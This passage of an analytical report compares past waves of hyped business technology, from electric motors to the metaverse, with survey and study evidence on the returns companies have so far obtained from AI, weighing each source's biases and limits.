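| Enterprise resource planning (ERP), 1990s | One system for the whole company | Over 60% of multinationals within about a decade | Adopters 2.3% to 4.2% more productive | Standard software in large companies |
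| E-commerce, from the mid-1990s | Shopping without shops | About 0.6% of US retail sales in late 1999, 16% in 2024 | Growing sales, many failed companies | An ordinary way to shop |
| Corporate blockchain, from about 2016 | Records that rivals could share and trust | Several of the largest shipping lines by 2021 | Two large projects abandoned | Some specialised uses |
| The metaverse, from 2021 | Work and shopping in virtual worlds | No reliable count | Losses of about $58 billion in one division of Meta, 2021 to 2024 | Headsets, games and some training |

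### Electric motors

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned steel shafts that ran along the ceilings, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks: the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, one breakdown could stop a whole room, and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts.

Manufacturers began by replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor and keeping the shafts. In the 1890s some of them gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Eventually they put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead.

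Sellers had promised to cut coal bills by 20% to 60%. Factories that gave each group of machines an electric motor typically saved 20% to 25%. But fuel was at most about 3% of the cost of making a product, so saving a quarter of it lowered total costs by less than 1%.

Rearranging the factory was worth much more. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same space, machines and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors and may have chosen favourable reports. But the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, a buyer of motors, said he would have installed them even if they had used several times as much power as the old system.

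National figures took much longer to change. Output per hour in US manufacturing rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, then by 72% over the next ten years. The economist Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper, which *The Dynamo & the Computer* summarises. Owners had no reason to scrap steam-powered factories that still worked. Many added motors to their old shafts, and architects and engineers needed years to learn to design something better.

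Productivity growth also tended to accelerate more in the 1920s in industries that installed more motors, and this relationship statistically accounts for about half of the acceleration. The motors may not have caused all of that half, because a growing industry builds more new factories and may also become more productive for other reasons. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, reject a purely technological explanation of the surge.

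Some early buyers of electric motors gained at once, before anyone redesigned factories around them. By 1891, electricity was usually cheaper than steam for companies that needed only a little power, because small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel. Printers and clothing makers also wanted clean, steady power. In 1889, printing and publishing had more than a quarter of all the motor capacity in US manufacturing.

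Some early predictions about electric motors were badly wrong. *How They Won the Market Electric Motors in Competition with Steam Engines* (Wengenroth, 1993) describes the hope that the motors would revive craft shops and small businesses and end the dominance of large factories. Instead, engineers were soon writing about unusually large electric factories.

### Total quality management

Promoters of total quality management argued that preventing defects would cost a company less than correcting them. The method spread well beyond manufacturing, and by the end of 1993 more than a third of American hospitals had active programmes, according to the Catholic Health Association's *Involving Physicians in TQM*. But a company could announce a programme and change very little, so a study of every company that claimed to use the method would partly measure the effect of announcing it.

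Hendricks and Singhal avoided this problem by studying companies that had won quality awards. In *Does Implementing an Effective TQM Program Actually Improve Operating Performance?* (1997), they compared the winners with similar companies from six years before the award to three years after it. The winners did better on several measures based on operating income, the profit from a company's normal business. According to Quality Digest, Hendricks and Singhal looked for results from one year before the first award because they assumed that a company must already have put its programme in place to win.

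However, judges may prefer companies that are well run in other ways, and those companies might have earned more even without the programme. In *Can winners be losers?*, a study of large Japanese manufacturers that won the Deming Prize for quality, Iaquinto (1999) also warns that competing for such awards can strain a company's resources and distract it from the rest of its business.

Award winners' gains are compatible with Staw and Epstein's finding that large companies associated with the method did not become noticeably more profitable. Suppose 100 companies adopt it. Twenty adopt it thoroughly and raise their profits by 10%, while the other 80 see theirs fall by 2% because of spending on training and consultants. Award winners will come from the successful 20, but the average adopter's profits rise by only 0.4%.

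In *Customization Or Conformity?* (1997), Westphal, Gulati and Shortell studied more than 2,700 American hospitals. They found that early adopters of total quality management adapted it to their own circumstances to become more efficient, while later adopters tended to copy the standard version and gained legitimacy by doing so. This fits O'Neill and colleagues' account of how adoptions of an innovation can go from good to bad as it spreads.

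Hospitals that adopted the method early may have gained because they had better managers, who would have improved the hospital with some other method, rather than because they were early. It was reasonable for a late adopter to want legitimacy, but one that wanted efficiency could still have asked which parts of the method suited its own wards.

The term "total quality management" has largely gone out of use, but manufacturers still count defects, look for their causes and ask production-line workers for help.

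### Reengineering and the 70% failure rate

Business process reengineering began with a 1990 article by Michael Hammer and became famous through a 1993 book by Hammer and James Champy. *Business Process Reengineering* (Balachandran, 1999) quotes their definition, which calls for "radical redesign" of how a company works to achieve "dramatic improvements" in cost, quality, service and speed. In a 1994 survey by CSC Index, 69% of American companies had some reengineering under way. Champy chaired CSC Index, a consultancy, so the firm had good reason to publicise a high number.

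Two years later, 60% of companies in a Louis Harris survey had started a formal reengineering project in the previous two years, mainly to cut costs. But reengineering did not score well in 1996, when the consultancy Bain asked executives at 1,000 companies to rate management tools.

The common claim that 70% of reengineering projects fail goes back to Hammer and Champy's 1993 book. In a passage that Entrepreneur's *Debunked* reproduces, they gave an "unscientific estimate" that as many as 50% to 70% of organisations that tried reengineering did not achieve the dramatic results they had intended.

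Other writers made the claim much stronger. Bain & Company's *The User's Guide to Reengineering* opens by saying that 70% of all reengineering efforts fail, and attributes this to Hammer. It omits the lower end of his range and his warning that the estimate was unscientific. By the end, the article claims that Bain's own approach can turn the 70% risk into "near-guaranteed success", so the high failure rate helps promote the firm's services.

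Bain also defined failure differently from Hammer and Champy. In one of its examples, a pharmaceutical company's plan would have halved the staff of several headquarters departments, but the managers lost their nerve and cut staff by 25%. Bain calls the project successful, though not radical. If the managers had intended the full cut, Hammer and Champy could have counted it among the 50% to 70% of projects that failed.

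In 2000, Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria extended the claim about reengineering to all organisational change. StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?* quotes their statement that about 70% of all change initiatives fail, which they called a "brutal fact" without giving a source. Hammer had already disowned the reengineering claim in a book with Steven Stanton.

In *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?* (2011), Hughes examined five published versions of the 70 per cent failure claim and found no valid and reliable evidence for any of them. The number continued to spread. In *Reflections* (2022), Hughes describes how the guest editors of an academic journal cited the 2011 paper to support the claim that most changes fail. The journal refused to publish a correction.

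Nobody knows how often reengineering succeeded, partly because companies used the word for different things. Government Executive's *BPR Breakdown?* (1997) reported critics' complaint that reengineering was very hard to separate from cutting jobs. If a company redesigned its billing and dismissed a fifth of its staff in the same year, it would be hard to tell how much the redesign had lowered its costs. A retrospective in strategy+business argues that reengineering crashed because it "didn't go far enough". That may be true of some companies, but a supporter could give the same explanation for any disappointing project.

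### Enterprise resource planning

The promised benefit of ERP was more specific. When a salesperson enters an order, the same system can update the production plan, check the customer's credit and prepare the invoice. *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (Hitt, Wu and Zhou, 2002) reports that a typical installation cost about $15 million, most of it for consultants and other services rather than software. On average, installation took 21 months, and companies began to see benefits after 31 months.

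Hitt and colleagues used the sales records of SAP, the largest supplier, to identify about 350 listed American companies that adopted its software between 1986 and 1998. These companies were 2.3% to 4.2% more productive than others, after allowing for industry and year. The stock market also valued them about 13% more highly relative to their assets. Among large companies, that difference shrank to less than 3% after allowing for their computers.

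Better companies may have been more likely to buy ERP, so Hitt and colleagues also compared adopters with their own earlier performance. On one measure, productivity was 3.6% higher during installation than before it, but 1.1% lower after completion. Neither difference is statistically significant, and there were few observations after completion, so the study provides little evidence about lasting gains. The pattern is almost the reverse of the J-curve, in which the dip comes first. One possible reason is that parts of the system were already working before the company declared the project finished.

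Companies that installed the software's manufacturing, finance and human resources modules did better than companies that also installed its project management module. Hitt and colleagues suggest that the added complexity may have outweighed the extra module's benefits.

SAP supplied the data, and one of the researchers was his university's liaison with the company. But companies that used another supplier's ERP counted as non-adopters, which probably worked against SAP by making the difference between the groups look smaller than it was.

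An average can hide very bad projects. In July 1999 Hershey Foods, the chocolate maker, started the final phase of a new company-wide system just as its busiest shipping season began. In September, Hershey Foods (1999) warned that problems with customer service, warehousing and orders could leave its earnings per share for the year 8% to 10% below the $2.40 it had expected. Hershey Foods' *Form 10-Q* (1999) shows third-quarter sales down 12% from a year earlier and profit down about 19%. The new system did not cause all of the decline, because Hershey had also sold its pasta business in January.

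Hershey kept the system, and in Hershey Foods' *Proxy Statement and 2000 Annual Report to Stockholders* (2001), the chairman wrote that staff had fixed the remaining faults and that the system had worked well through the next busy season. Comparable sales grew by 7.6% in 2000. A chairman writing to shareholders would stress the recovery, and good sales don't prove that the system repaid its cost. Still, a researcher who recorded the project as a failure in late 1999 would have had to change the entry a year later.

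Better software would not have solved all of Hershey's problems, because its warehouses also had too few loading docks for the busiest months. This shortage made the bad start worse. A new distribution centre with 160 dock doors helped the company recover.

### E-commerce

Online shopping shows that a technology can succeed even when companies selling it fail. Pets.com closed in November 2000, nine months after going public. The online grocer Webvan went bankrupt the following July. It had signed a $1 billion contract for warehouses across the United States before it knew whether its first ones could make money. Amazon survived, but its shares lost more than 90% of their value between late 1999 and late 2001.

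E-commerce grew from roughly 0.6% of US retail sales at the end of 1999 to about 16% in 2024, according to the Census Bureau. Webvan's backers lost their money even though they were right that people would order groceries over the internet.

Unlike Webvan, an ordinary shop could open a small website, see what customers bought and expand later. But the growth of e-commerce did not guarantee the shop a profit. Once every competitor sold online, customers could easily compare prices and may have received much of the benefit.

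### Corporate blockchain

Shipping a container can involve a carrier, ports, customs officers, banks and many documents. IBM and the shipping company Maersk launched TradeLens in 2018 to keep this information on a shared blockchain platform. According to PierNext's *The closure of TradeLens*, the goal was to bring all the world's maritime logistics into one system.

Some of Maersk's largest competitors joined TradeLens. IBM's *CMA CGM and MSC Complete TradeLens Integration and Join as Foundation Carriers* (2020) announced two of them, and IBM (2021) reported that Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express had also joined. Anyone who judged the platform by its membership would have thought it was succeeding.

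In November 2022, Maersk and IBM announced that they would close TradeLens early the next year. Maersk (2022) said that they had built "a viable platform" but had not achieved "full global industry collaboration", and that TradeLens could not meet its financial expectations. Maersk could have afforded to continue, because high freight rates had given it record years, according to ABI Research. A blockchain can make it harder for one member to alter a shared record secretly, but that doesn't give a shipping line a reason to strengthen a platform that its biggest rival helped create.

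In the same month, the Australian Securities Exchange scrapped a plan, announced in 2017, to settle share trades using blockchain-style software from the company Digital Asset. The software was meant to replace the exchange's ageing settlement system, which records who owns which shares after a trade. The exchange wrote off about A$250 million and later chose a conventional product.

Lack of cooperation between rivals is a much weaker explanation for the Australian failure, because the exchange ran the settlement system and could tell its users to switch. The project suffered delays and technical difficulties. The exchange's later choice suggests that ordinary software could meet its needs, though two prominent failures with different causes don't prove that blockchain has no business use.

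### The metaverse

In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta and predicted that people would work, shop and meet friends in connected virtual worlds. Other large companies set up their own teams, but in March 2023 Disney closed its metaverse unit and Microsoft shut AltspaceVR, a virtual meeting place it had bought in 2017.

Meta kept spending on virtual and augmented reality. Its Reality Labs division, which works on both, reported operating losses of about $58 billion from 2021 to 2024. That total overstates Meta's losses on virtual worlds, because the division also makes headsets and smart glasses and does research that may take many years to pay off.

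The figure is even weaker evidence of the return to an ordinary adopter. Meta was trying to build the technology, whereas a clothing brand that opened a virtual shop may have spent no more than it would on an advertising campaign. If the shop attracted few visitors, the brand could close it at a small loss. Researchers have much better evidence of the costs of such waves to their most famous promoters than to everyone else.

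### Why the record is biased

The number of these seven that lasted is a weak basis for estimating AI's chances, because it depends on what counts as lasting. Electric motors, ERP and e-commerce clearly lasted. Total quality management and reengineering count only if leaving useful practices behind is enough, so the total ranges from three to five.

Even a precise count of these technologies would be weak evidence of how often hyped technologies last. If four of seven randomly chosen technologies had lasted, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. These weren't chosen at random either, since people remember them for their large promises and dramatic endings.

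Many failures never become public. Hershey's failure did because the company had to explain a fall in sales to its shareholders, but a private company could have kept quiet. Successes also disappear from the record, because people stop thinking of them as fads. Hardly anyone would now put spreadsheets or bar codes on a list of overhyped technologies.

These omissions have opposite effects on the apparent success rate. Suppose 30 of 100 hyped technologies eventually pay off. If people who write about fads mention 30% of the failures but only 20% of the successes, their accounts include 21 failures and 6 successes, which suggests a success rate of 22%. If business magazines mention 60% of the successes but only 10% of the failures, their accounts include 18 successes and 7 failures, which suggests a success rate of 72%.

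A better estimate would start with a list made before the results were known, such as every technology a trade magazine promoted in 1995, and follow each one, including those that soon vanished. The studies of Gartner's old hype cycles come closest, but they tested whether technologies followed a curve, not whether adopters made money.

A company that looks at past success rates also needs to decide what counts as success. ERP lasted as a technology, and the average adopter may have become a few per cent more productive. Yet Hitt and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 90% of ERP projects finished late or over budget. An executive could truthfully call ERP a success or a disaster, depending on whether they were judging the technology, the typical buyer's results, or the original schedule and budget.

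Earlier waves show that a technology can succeed after heavy promotion or fail despite wide adoption. They don't provide a reliable estimate of the chance that the next one will pay off. People readily accept such estimates without good evidence, as they did with the 70% failure rate.

### Were there any early signs?

The speed of adoption was a poor guide to whether a technology would pay off. Reengineering went from a magazine article to most large companies' plans in about four years, while electric motors took nearly four decades to supply most factory power. Early disasters were also a poor guide, since e-commerce and ERP proved worthwhile despite the failures at Webvan and Hershey. The accuracy of the original promise mattered little too, as electric motors were expected to save coal, but that turned out to be one of their smaller benefits.

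A more promising sign is that some buyers gained early, without waiting for others to adopt the technology. A printer in 1890 could benefit from a motor even if no other printer had one, whereas TradeLens needed most of the shipping industry to join before it could deliver what it promised. But depending on other adopters only makes success harder, so this sign would have misled anyone judging the telephone, which was also of little use to the first person who had one.

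Another possible sign is that buyers find benefits the sellers never mentioned. Devine quotes an engineer at a motor manufacturer who admitted that factories had bought motors to save coal and then discovered other savings that mattered more. The engineer worked for a seller, but buyers such as Baldwin described similar benefits. These reports date from about 1901, when motors supplied only a small share of factory power, so an attentive manufacturer could have used this evidence.

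Someone looking back can always find signs like these. With only seven cases, a sign that has nothing to do with success will sometimes seem to predict it perfectly. If a researcher tries 20 irrelevant signs, each present or absent in each case as if by a coin toss, there is about a 27% chance that at least one will perfectly separate the lasting technologies from the others. Independent early gains and unexpected benefits make sense as signs for other reasons, but these cases can't confirm that they work.

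### Does the comparison with AI hold?

People who expect AI to pay off eventually can point to electric motors. David compared computers to motors in 1990, about 20 years after the invention of the microprocessor. Computers had barely affected productivity by then, and the same had been true of motors 20 years after the first power stations. American productivity growth sped up in the late 1990s but slowed again about a decade later. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* brings David's paper into the discussion of generative AI.

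Like the J-curve, though, the comparison can't distinguish a slow success from a failure. Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of paying off, and that 80% of successful technologies and all unsuccessful ones show no clear gains in their first few years. If no gains appear, the chance of success falls to 44%, so early disappointment is only weak evidence against the technology.

AI could pay off faster than motors did. Marlow can get an AI assistant over the internet, whereas a factory owner might have had to put up a new building. AI developers also release better models every few months. Unlike a motor, an AI system can help with its own installation by writing some of the software that connects it to Marlow's claims records.

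It could also take longer than those advantages suggest because, as David pointed out, a company's ways of handling information don't wear out. Steam-powered factories eventually needed replacing, which gave their owners a chance to build something different, but Marlow's procedure for approving claims could last 40 years without needing to be replaced.

Reengineering casts some doubt on the claim that AI will pay off once companies redesign their work. Executives in the 1990s heard much the same advice about computers, and many were unhappy with the results. One difference may be that factory owners could visit a plant where a particular layout had raised output, while executives were often told only in general terms to make radical changes. If so, one insurer's redesigned claims process, with figures from before and after, would be better evidence for Marlow than a call to rethink everything.

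The blockchain cases are much more comparable to some uses of AI than to others. An assistant that summarises claims files can help Marlow even if no other insurer has one, so it doesn't share TradeLens's main weakness. AI agents that negotiate repairs with garages and payments with other insurers might share it, because those companies would have to let the agents into their systems and agree on who pays for mistakes.

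The rapid improvement of AI models also limits what companies can learn from old failures. If an assistant misread a third of Marlow's handwritten claim forms in March, a new model may read them properly by September, making the earlier trial a poor guide. A manufacturer's reasons for rejecting motors in 1895 stayed valid for longer. But if the March trial failed because handlers didn't want drafts, or because a regulator insisted on a person's signature, the new model may fail for the same reason.

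## What returns have companies had from AI so far?

Around the end of 2025, about nine in ten executives said that AI had not changed their company's productivity. A few months earlier, about three in four managers at large American companies had said that generative AI was earning a positive return. Both groups may be right, because the first survey asked about productivity and the second about returns.

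Studies of single tasks provide the most reliable evidence, because researchers can compare workers who have AI with similar workers who don't. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) cites two. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time spent on professional writing tasks by 37%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI made call-centre workers 14% more productive, with the less experienced gaining most.

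Such gains shrink when they are averaged over a whole company. If a quarter of Marlow Mutual's staff spend a fifth of their time writing, and AI cuts that time by 37%, Marlow saves 1.85% of its working hours. It earns a return only if it uses those hours for something valuable, such as handling more claims without hiring. To learn whether companies do this, researchers have to study whole companies, relying mostly on executives' estimates, company accounts and records of AI use.

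### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest survey. The researchers put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 companies in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped recruit the executives in three of the countries, and the survey teams in the US and UK confirmed each person's position by telephone. This matters because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors, up to 80% of respondents according to one study the paper cites.

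| Country | Companies using AI | No effect on productivity in the past three years | Average gain expected over the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 0.9% |
| All four | 69% | 89% | 1.4% |

More than 90% also reported no effect on employment. Australia had the fewest companies using AI but the most reporting an effect on productivity, so the number of adopters is a poor guide to the results.

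The 89% of companies that reported no effect from AI appear to include some that didn't use it, so the figure makes AI look slightly less useful than it was. If all of the 31% that didn't use AI reported no effect, then 11 of every 69 companies that used it, or 16%, reported one.

Executives chose from five bands for AI's effect on productivity, such as a gain of less than 5% or more than 5%. Yotzov and colleagues counted the smaller effects as 2.5% and the larger ones as 7.5%, which gave an average productivity gain of 0.29% over three years, or about 2.6% among companies that reported any effect. These averages are approximate because a company that gained 1%, for example, would have counted as 2.5%.

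The survey defined productivity as sales per employee, which misses some kinds of return. If Marlow used AI to replace an outside firm that typed up its documents, its profit would rise but its sales per employee would stay the same. The three-year period also began before many companies had adopted AI. In the UK, the share of companies using AI rose from 61% to 71% in less than a year, so some had only a few months of experience to report.

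Executives expected AI to raise productivity much more over the next three years, but 60% still expected it to have no effect. Most of the average forecast gain of 1.4% comes from the 12% of companies that expected to gain more than 5%. If each of those companies is counted as gaining 7.5%, together they contribute 0.9 of the 1.4 percentage points.

These executives have a good record of forecasting their companies' sales and employment a year ahead, but predicting what one fast-changing technology will add over three years is much harder. Their employees expected less from AI. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), American workers expected it to raise productivity by 0.9%, while American executives expected 2.3%.

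### Many users, little spending

The effects may be small partly because most companies have bought very little AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 American financial executives near the end of 2025. The median company with fewer than 500 workers planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median larger company $300,000. Per employee, that was $357 at the smaller companies and $258 at the larger ones. Most of the money was for subscriptions, services and training rather than hardware or software development.

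At such prices, a tiny increase in sales can pay for the software. Suppose Ashby, another insurer, has sales of $300,000 per employee and spends $300 per employee on AI each year. If AI raises sales by 0.29%, Ashby sells another $870 per employee. The extra sales cover the $300 if Ashby keeps at least 35 cents of each extra dollar after paying claims and other costs.

The subscription may be the smaller part of the bill, though. If each employee also spends two hours a month learning to use AI and checking its work, at $50 an hour, Ashby's cost rises by $1,200 to $1,500, and the same gain in sales no longer covers it. Few surveys measure this time, and a company can easily leave it out of its calculation.

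Baslandze and colleagues also found that companies that considered it very important to develop or improve products with AI reported productivity gains in 2025 about 0.8 percentage points higher than other companies that invested in AI. The difference was the same for those that wanted to reach or serve customers better. Companies that wanted to cut labour costs did not gain significantly more than others.

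This does not establish that companies should use AI for growth rather than savings. Baslandze and colleagues calculated productivity from sales and employment, so their measure would have missed a project that cut spending on outside lawyers. The companies also chose their own aims, and one with a promising product to launch may have been about to grow anyway.

### How a profitable project can leave no trace

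In June and July 2025, Korst and Puntoni (2025) surveyed about 800 senior decision-makers at American companies with more than 1,000 employees for *Accountable Acceleration*, a report by the Wharton School and the consultancy GBK Collective. Nearly three-quarters said their investments in generative AI already had a positive return, and four in five expected one within two to three years.

This result can be consistent with the first survey, because an AI project can earn a high return and still be too small to noticeably change a company's productivity. Marlow's AI assistant returned 50% in its first year, on gains of $1.2 million. If Marlow's annual sales are $500 million, the gain equals 0.24% of them. A Marlow executive could truthfully report a positive return to Korst and Puntoni and no effect on the company's productivity to Yotzov and colleagues.

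The $1.2 million still has to be a real gain, and Korst and Puntoni could not check that. They report that 72% of respondents' companies formally measured the return on generative AI. If everyone answered both questions, the share who called the return positive and whose companies had measured it could be between about 47% and 72%. Even a formal measurement may leave out staff time or lack a comparison group, and adding a comparison group turned Marlow's 50% return into a loss.

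Among vice-presidents and above, 81% thought the return was positive, compared with 69% of middle managers. The survey can't show which group was right. Vice-presidents may see company-wide figures that managers don't, but they are also more likely to have approved the spending. Middle managers are closer to the work and may notice more of the time spent correcting mistakes.

GBK, which carried out the research, sells advice on marketing strategy, and Korst has also founded an AI consultancy. The largest companies in the survey, with sales of at least $2 billion, were more likely than others to say it was too early to judge. More surveys should offer that answer, since respondents who must choose between success and failure may guess.

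### Did 95% of organisations get no return?

MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) claims that companies had invested $30 billion to $40 billion in generative AI and that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return". The 95% figure spread through the business press in August 2025. NANDA, a project that began at the MIT Media Lab, develops ways for AI agents to find and work with one another.

According to Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals GenAI Divide* (2025), the MIT report was based on a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, 52 interviews, and 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences. Fortune's *MIT report 95 percent generative AI pilots at companies failing* (2025) instead lists 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Senior leaders who attend conferences may differ from other executives,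 for instance because they are looking for a solution to a problem.

The 95% seems to come from a statement about one kind of product. Of the organisations studied, 60% had evaluated AI tools built for a particular business task, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into use successfully. If all these percentages refer to the same organisations, the "failures" look quite different:

| Outcome with task-specific AI tools | Share of organisations |
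|---|---|
| Never evaluated one | 40% |
| Evaluated one but ran no pilot | 40% |
| Ran a pilot without reaching successful use | 15% |
| Reached successful use | 5% |

In MIT NANDA's report, four in five organisations had never run a pilot, so they could not have failed at one. Of those that had, one in four succeeded. That figure is uncertain because, as Raynovich (2025) complains in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, the report never explains whether its percentages are based on the same group of organisations.

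General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Copilot did much better, with nearly 40% of organisations reporting that they had deployed them. MIT NANDA argues that these tools mostly help individuals and do little for a company's profits. Even if that is right, a company that gets a little more work from each employee still gets some return.

The definition of success was also strict. A tool counted only if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor quoted by Raynovich, points out that an "unsuccessful" tool could therefore still bring some return. A tool that saved every lawyer ten minutes a day might pay for itself even if nobody called its effect marked.

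Many projects had too little time to succeed before MIT NANDA finished its research, which ran from January to June 2025. MIT NANDA found that large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use, so a large company would have had to start its pilot by about September 2024 to finish in time. MIT NANDA also warns that its observation periods may have missed longer-term trends.

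The numbers are also small. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations the researchers interviewed, two or three of them succeeded. Even if those 52 had been a random sample, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) notes that MIT NANDA might benefit from the impression that current methods don't work, though Fortune found no indication that it had skewed the results. NANDA blames the failures mainly on tools that cannot remember or learn, and recommends its own technology among the systems that it says will help companies solve this.

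Some of the criticism of the 95% failure rate goes too far. Raynovich argues that the rate is impossible because his firm has collected more than 130 cases of companies that benefited from AI. But if 10,000 companies tried AI and 95% failed, 500 would still have succeeded. Raynovich admits that the collection favours successful projects.

Other surveys support a milder claim, that companies have struggled to turn AI experiments into working systems. ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that 31% of the AI uses it studied had reached full production, twice the share in 2024. One in four initiatives was achieving the return companies expected from growth, similar to the share that met expectations in IBM's survey. In Deloitte's *State of AI 2026* (2026), 25% of respondents said their organisation had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production, though 54% expected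 to reach that level within three to six months. All three companies sell advice on AI, and none of these figures shows how many projects lost money.

Measuring only official projects may also miss much of the benefit. MIT NANDA found that about 40% of companies had bought a subscription to a general AI model, while employees at more than 90% used personal AI tools for work. If an employee pays $20 a month for an AI tool and finishes reports an hour earlier, the company may benefit without spending anything. That gain won't appear in any project's results, and if the employee uses the hour to rest, it won't appear in the company's accounts either.

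### Are companies in the dip of a J-curve?

Supporters of AI often explain disappointing results with the productivity J-curve, in which productivity dips before a reorganisation raises it. Two recent studies interpret their results this way.

Baslandze and colleagues asked executives how much AI had raised output per worker, and separately how much it had changed revenue and employment. Subtracting the percentage change in employment from the percentage change in revenue gives a second estimate of productivity growth. For example, if AI raises a company's revenue by 1% and reduces its staff by 0.5%, revenue per employee rises by about 1.5%.

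For 2025, the second estimate averaged 0.6%. When asked directly, executives reported much larger gains in output per worker, about 1.7% at smaller companies and 2.1% at larger ones. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that sales have not yet caught up with real improvements in how people work. They note that the gains executives reported for 2025 were close to the 1.8% that the executives' revenue and employment forecasts implied for 2026.

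Both numbers depend on executives' estimates of how much AI contributed, and the close match depends on the same executives' forecasts. The researchers took neither number from company accounts, so the gap is not a difference between what executives believed and what the accounts showed. The gap could also have other causes. Executives may notice how quickly AI writes a report but overlook the time staff spend correcting it. Staff may also produce longer reports that no customer will pay for.

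The gap is also not a dip, since even the second estimate was already positive in 2025. There is little sign of the heavy investment that would cause a dip. Most of these companies were spending a few hundred dollars per employee, mainly on subscriptions and services. They may also have put in a great deal of unrecorded staff time, though nobody has shown this.

A better test would compare the forecasts with actual results. If revenue per employee rises in 2026 by about as much as executives claimed for 2025, especially at companies that reorganised their work, the explanation will look much stronger. If executives again report gains that aren't reflected in revenue, they may have been too optimistic both times.

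Kikuchi claims that adopting generative AI reduced American banks' return on equity (profit divided by shareholders' capital) by 4.28 percentage points. The study uses data on 809 financial institutions from 2018 to 2025. Kikuchi calls the drop in returns an "implementation tax" and attributes it to spending on equipment, specialists and consultants that should pay off later.

Of the 809 institutions, only 126 banks had complete data, and the main comparison behind the number used 10 banks that adopted AI and 36 that didn't. The estimates for large banks rely on just four adopters, and those for small banks on six.

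Kikuchi also inferred adoption from banks' regulatory filings. A bank counted as an adopter from the first time its filings used certain keywords, including general phrases such as "digital transformation" and "AI strategy". A bank could count as an adopter before it had bought anything, while one that used AI without mentioning it in its filings would count as a non-adopter. Kikuchi says the results were similar after excluding routine warnings about risk, but excluding those warnings doesn't separate plans to use AI from actual use.

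A fall this large is hard to believe. The median bank in the data had assets of $5.8 billion and, judging by its profits, about $600 million of equity. A fall of 4.28 points would cost it roughly $26 million a year. The median large company surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues planned to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, less than an eightieth of that. A few banks spend far more, but AI would have to be extraordinarily expensive to explain an average fall of this size.

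The timing is also nearly the opposite of what we would expect if adoption had caused the loss. In Kikuchi's quarterly results, the adopters' profitability was falling relative to other banks before they first mentioned AI, and it improved in the quarter they mentioned it. Return on equity was 3.1 points below the comparison just before adoption, then recovered by 1.9 points.

Kikuchi's explanation is that banks had already begun to pay for the preparations. If so, comparing results before and after a bank first mentioned AI can't measure the cost of adoption, because much of that cost came earlier. The method is also supposed to match adopters with banks that had been performing similarly, and Kikuchi states that differences before adoption should be close to zero, but they weren't. It seems more likely that banks in difficulty started to talk about AI, or that something else hurt the adopters.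 The comparison begins in early 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed and many other American banks came under pressure.

Another part of the study found that AI-adopting banks were slightly more profitable than others. Kikuchi concludes that strong banks adopt first and then suffer a temporary loss, but the data can't show that the loss was temporary. With so few adopters and such inconsistent timing, the study is weak evidence that AI lowered banks' profits and even weaker evidence that the investment will pay off.

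### More use and more code

Records of what employees do with AI don't depend on executives' memories. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of ChatGPT that companies buy and manage centrally. Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI, which sells the product, and the other two were paid contractors.

Between June 2025 and March 2026, the amount of text and code that the product generated for its customers increased about sevenfold. Among customers that had joined by June 2025, it increased about fourfold. If those customers started with 100 units, they ended with 400 and newer customers added another 300, so about half of the growth came from organisations that already had the product.

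This is good evidence that companies kept using ChatGPT after they bought it. It is weaker evidence of a return, because the employees who use the product usually don't pay for it. The amount of text is also an unreliable measure of how much work gets done, since a newer model may write longer answers. The number of companies that renewed at full price after calculating their costs would be a better measure of value.

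Listed American companies that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise already had much higher revenue than those that didn't, with a median of $2.3 billion in 2024 compared with $210 million. The heaviest users also tended to have higher revenue and market value per employee. Chatterji and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused these differences, and more detailed calculations showed no clear link between adopters' earlier revenue per employee and how intensively they used it.

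They also found that the most junior employees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same company, while executives sent fewer than average. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Executives who estimate AI's value for surveys may therefore have less experience with it than the employees whose work it is supposed to change, and could miss some of its benefits and mistakes.

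Programmers leave unusually detailed records, so researchers can follow more of the path from using AI to producing something customers might want. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise.

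That result is evidence against the suspicion that the developers met the target by producing worse code. It isn't conclusive, because a developer who has to submit twice as many changes can split one large change into two small ones. The number of reversals also doubles if the total number of changes doubles and the share reversed stays the same. If the company used to reverse 2 changes out of 100, it now reverses 4 out of 200, and someone has to find and fix the problem behind each reversal.

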